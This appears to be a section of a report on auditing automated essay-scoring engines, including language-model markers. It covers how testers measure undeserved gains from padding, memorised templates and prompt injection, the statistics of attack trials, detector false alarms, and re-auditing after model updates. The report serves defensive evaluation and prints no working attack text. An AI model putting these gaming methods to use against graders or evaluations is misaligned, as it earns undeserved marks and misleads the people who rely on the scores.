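*Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way to measure the effect of a trick. The engine marks a set of answers, the tester alters them all in the same way, and the engine marks them again. The document is an ETS patent that ETS lists as active, so a regulator wanting to require this exact method in the United States would have to check whether test owners needed a licence.

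The engine's two marks are not enough on their own, because the alteration may also change what the answer deserves. If *E* is the engine's mark, *H* is the human mark, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after the change, then

$$\text{undeserved gain} = (E_2 - E_1) - (H_2 - H_1)$$

Suppose the engine and the human markers both give a good essay 4. After a tester fills it with irrelevant sentences, the humans give it 2 and the engine gives it 3. The engine's mark has fallen, but the essay now gets one mark more than it deserves. An auditor who looked only for rising marks would miss this gain. A template or nonsense essay has no original version, so its gain is the engine's mark minus the human one.

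Human marking also reveals mistakes by the testers. In the medical study, three of the simulated gaming answers that the researchers had labelled as incorrect exactly matched correct answers by real candidates. Three in nearly 16,000 did not harm that study, but in an audit, an engine that correctly accepted such an answer would appear to have failed.

People don't always agree about altered answers. Kabra and colleagues say that their 200 human raters always gave the altered essay a lower mark, but their table shows that between 3% and 15% gave it a higher one, depending on the alteration. These raters were survey respondents, and trained markers may do better. The two expert raters in Singla and colleagues' study agreed that nearly every kind of damaged essay should lose marks.

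Memorised templates are harder to identify. Hughes and Clesham report that even expert markers can miss them, so two markers should read each answer without knowing where it came from. A senior marker who knows how the testers made the answer can then check every apparent success.

An audit also needs ordinary answers for comparison, which the 2001 study of e-rater lacked. Engines and humans sometimes differ by two marks even on honest work, so the auditor has to decide before testing how large a gain counts as a success, and set that threshold high enough that unaltered answers almost never reach it.

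### Good answers that look wrong

An engine could pass all these tests by giving low marks to anything unusual. The same audit therefore has to include answers that look odd but deserve good marks, such as:

- a correct explanation in words that no training answer used
- an excellent answer that is much shorter than usual
- an answer by a child who spells by sound
- an essay that restates the question and then answers it well
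- an essay about AI that quotes an instruction to a chatbot

Some of these test answers are easy to generate, but answers from real candidates are better. Walsh and Ivan tested misspellings by changing letters at random, but they note that human spelling mistakes follow patterns. Random changes can show that a scoring engine copes with damaged text in general, but not that it treats candidates with dyslexia or a particular first language fairly.

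If an engine gives separate marks for different qualities, an auditor can also change one quality at a time, and only the mark for that quality should change. Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite 26 strong answers so that only one quality, such as grammar, became worse. Two trained raters then checked each rewrite.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers try 300 independent padded answers and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

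$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that this kind of padding succeeds less than about 1% of the time. The result doesn't apply to templates or prompt injection, each of which needs its own 300 attempts.

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 answers use only ten templates, with 30 different topics inserted into each, and a template either always works or never does. Then the testers have made only ten independent attempts, and if all ten fail, that shows only that fewer than about 26% of such templates work. A set of attacks therefore needs many authors and many starting texts.

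A 1% success rate is low for a candidate who tries one trick once, but a tutor who tried 300 different tricks at that rate would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked, and could then sell it to candidates. Some testers should therefore work as a tutor would, seeing the mark after each attempt and refining their best ideas. The audit should report how many hours and attempts they needed to find a working trick, and how often that trick works on new answers.

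Requiring no successes would also fail some good engines. Suppose each of the six kinds of attack succeeds against an engine once in 1,000 attempts. There is about an 83% chance that at least one of the 1,800 attempts would succeed and the engine would fail the audit. A fairer rule would allow up to three successes in 775 attempts of each kind. This rule gives nearly the same 1% limit with the same confidence, and the good engine would pass all six tests about 95% of the time, but it requires more than twice as many answers.

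Average gains would be a poor basis for the pass mark because they can hide large gains on a few answers. Walsh and Ivan chose a sample of 545 answers because simulations showed that at least 500 would measure an average effect precisely. But if a trick added three marks to 4% of answers and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.12 marks, or about a tenth of a standard deviation on their test. That would look negligible unless the auditor also counted large individual gains.

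How much a gain in marks matters depends on how the exam uses them. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) summarises a 2012 framework that recommends finding out which characteristics of an answer make machine scoring invalid, and replacing human marks with machine marks in a simulation to measure the effect on the reported results. An auditor could run the same simulation with gamed answers. A trick that adds two marks to one short answer may not change anyone's grade, but two extra marks on a pass-or-fail essay could.

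### Flags and random checks

The pass mark should apply to the final result, after any flags and human checks, because that is what the candidate receives. The auditor also has to measure these safeguards separately, since a flag that seems accurate can still be wrong most of the time.

Suppose 500 of 100,000 scripts are gamed, and a flag catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest scripts.

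| | Gamed scripts | Honest scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 995 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 98,505 |

About two-thirds of the flagged scripts are honest. Flagging still works well if humans review the flagged scripts, because they can find nearly all the gaming by reading only 1,470 scripts. But giving every flagged script an automatic zero would wrongly take marks from 995 honest candidates.

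Real detectors may do worse. The version of Pearson's essay detector that Samant and colleagues tested caught 58% of heavily templated essays, which would be about 290 of these 500. It raised no false alarms on 51 other essays, but by the same calculation as before, this shows only that its false alarm rate is probably below about 6%. At 6%, it would flag almost 6,000 honest scripts in this example. An audit of a flag therefore needs thousands of honest scripts. ETS used more than 400,000 to check its nonsense detector.

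Random human checks don't depend on recognising a trick in advance. If humans mark a random 25% of scripts and ten candidates have used a trick, the chance that the sample contains none of the ten is

$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.06$$

A random 25% check is likely to include at least one of ten gamed scripts, but on average it includes only two or three, and the others keep their marks. With a 10% sample, the chance of missing all ten rises to about 35%. Such checks are mainly useful as a warning, and only if someone investigates each script with a large gap between the human and machine marks. An exam board that finds a trick this way should search all the other scripts for it before releasing results.

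### Who runs the audit and what they publish

A supplier should test its own engine, but it has an incentive not to look too hard for flaws. For the required audit, a regulator or exam board should therefore choose the testers. The supplier should give them access without a right to veto the findings, so the terms ETS offered Perelman would be unacceptable.

The team should include people who know how candidates prepare, such as former candidates and coaches, as well as specialists in testing and AI. Singla and colleagues' mix of experts and ordinary candidates is a reasonable example to follow. If the engine fails, the supplier can use the successful attacks to improve it, but the next audit needs new ones. Otherwise the engine may pass because it was trained on the same attacks.

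The public report should give the engine's version, the number of testers and hours, what the testers knew, and the number of attempts and successes for each kind of attack. It should also give false alarm rates for different groups of candidates. The exact wording of tricks that worked, the stored attack answers and the thresholds for flags should stay with the regulator and the auditors. Keeping the stored answers secret also prevents the supplier from training the engine on them.

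### When a changed model needs a new audit

An audit applies only to the version the testers attacked. Sunkavalli provides the best evidence of how much a new version can change the marks. On the Brazilian essays, which are marked out of 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 more than Nova Lite. The smallest of the five shifts, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, was 19 points. Even successive Sonnet updates shifted marks in opposite directions, so an exam board can't predict the effect of an update.

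Having both versions mark the same stored essays is a cheap way to detect a shift. If the difference between the two marks varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of *s*, the uncertainty in the average shift over *m* essays is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Sunkavalli found values of *s* between 47 and 104 points. At 47, the uncertainty is about 10.5 points with 20 essays and 4.7 with 100. A 19-point shift is less than twice the uncertainty with 20 essays, so it could easily go unnoticed, but it is four times the uncertainty with 100. Similarly, in Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest shift took about 100.

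Exam boards can correct a general shift in marks. Adjusting each version's marks to match 100 human-marked essays removed almost all of the 133-point drop on average. But this doesn't make individual marks accurate. After a similar adjustment, one inexpensive model still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600, judged against the human marks.

A steady average also doesn't show that the attacks still fail. A new version might mark ordinary essays exactly as before but follow an instruction that the old one ignored, so the exam board has to rerun the stored attacks as well as the ordinary essays. The following rules are an inference from these results and Pearson's experience.

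| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model version, training or marking instructions change | Run 100 stored essays and all the stored attacks before the engine marks again |
| The average shifts by more than the exam can tolerate | Adjust the marks against human ones, then run both sets again |
| An attack that used to fail now works, or the engine's design changes | Carry out a new audit |
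| Nothing appears to have changed | Run the stored essays at the start, middle and end of each marking season |
| A year passes, or a new trick spreads among candidates | Have testers develop new attacks |

Changes to the marking instructions belong in the table because, in Sunkavalli's study, rewording the English mark scheme considerably changed which models marked most harshly. The regular checks are needed because a supplier can change a model without changing its name. Sunkavalli checked for this by having the same 12 essays marked repeatedly during the study.

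The last rule covers changes in candidates' behaviour. An engine can become easier to game even if nobody modifies it, as happened when Pearson's candidates switched to new templates.

### What would it cost?

Most of the cost of an audit would be paying people, and machine marking would be a small part. The whole of Sunkavalli's study used about 110,000 language model requests, which cost about $460 in total.

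If an audit used 300 attempts at each of the six kinds of attack, 300 unusual good answers and 300 ordinary ones, it would need 2,400 answers for each question. Having people mark each answer twice would cost about $4,800 per question, at the rate of about a dollar a mark implied by the Texas estimates. Texas used 24 questions in spring 2024, each with its own trained model, so the marking for all of them would cost about $115,000. Employing 20 testers for ten days at $400 a day, with software generating most of the answers, would add $80,000.

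The total of $195,000 is about 2% of the $9.8 million that Texas reportedly saved in the first year. Sue Lottridge's team at Cambium scores more than 20 million responses a year across many states, according to her ASU+GSV Summit speaker biography. At that volume, the audit would cost about a cent per response. The testers' pay is invented and the real figure could be several times higher, but the cost would still be modest for a large programme.

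The audit would be a heavier burden for a small exam board than for a large one. Estonia had only 7,672 twelfth-grade essays in 2024, so the testers' pay alone would come to about ten dollars an essay. Small boards that use the same engine could split the cost of the general attacks and pay separately only for those specific to their questions. A board that couldn't afford even that could keep a human marker for every answer.

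### Would an audit teach candidates to cheat?

Publishing a working trick before the exam board has fixed the weakness would be irresponsible. But the general kinds of attack are already public, and coaches sell templates without help from auditors. Candidates would learn very little about which padding to use from a report that padding succeeded in four of 300 attempts.

A more serious risk is that testers could leak or sell what they find. Exam boards already trust question writers and markers with valuable secrets, and could hold testers to similar contracts and penalties. They could also divide the kinds of attack among testers, so that no single tester knows all the weaknesses. Some risk would remain, but without an audit, the tutors who find a trick may be the only people who know about it.

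### Human markers never take this test

Supporters of machine marking could fairly object that nobody requires human markers to resist 1,800 attacks. Human markers face some checks, such as planted answers with known marks, but these seldom include attempts to game the marking.

The audit would partly correct this, because human markers would read the same essays without knowing which were attacks. If they gave a template undeserved marks as often as the engine did, replacing the engine with people would not solve the problem. The exam board would do better to change the question, for instance by asking candidates to respond to a specific text instead of discussing a general topic.

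A stricter pass mark for the engine would still be reasonable, because when one engine marks everyone, every candidate can use a trick that works on it. Switching engines can also change the standard much more than switching trained markers. In Sunkavalli's English-language tests, harshness varied 8 to 15 times as much among 11 language models as between two trained human markers. The exact ratio is uncertain because the comparison covers only one pair of markers for each essay question.
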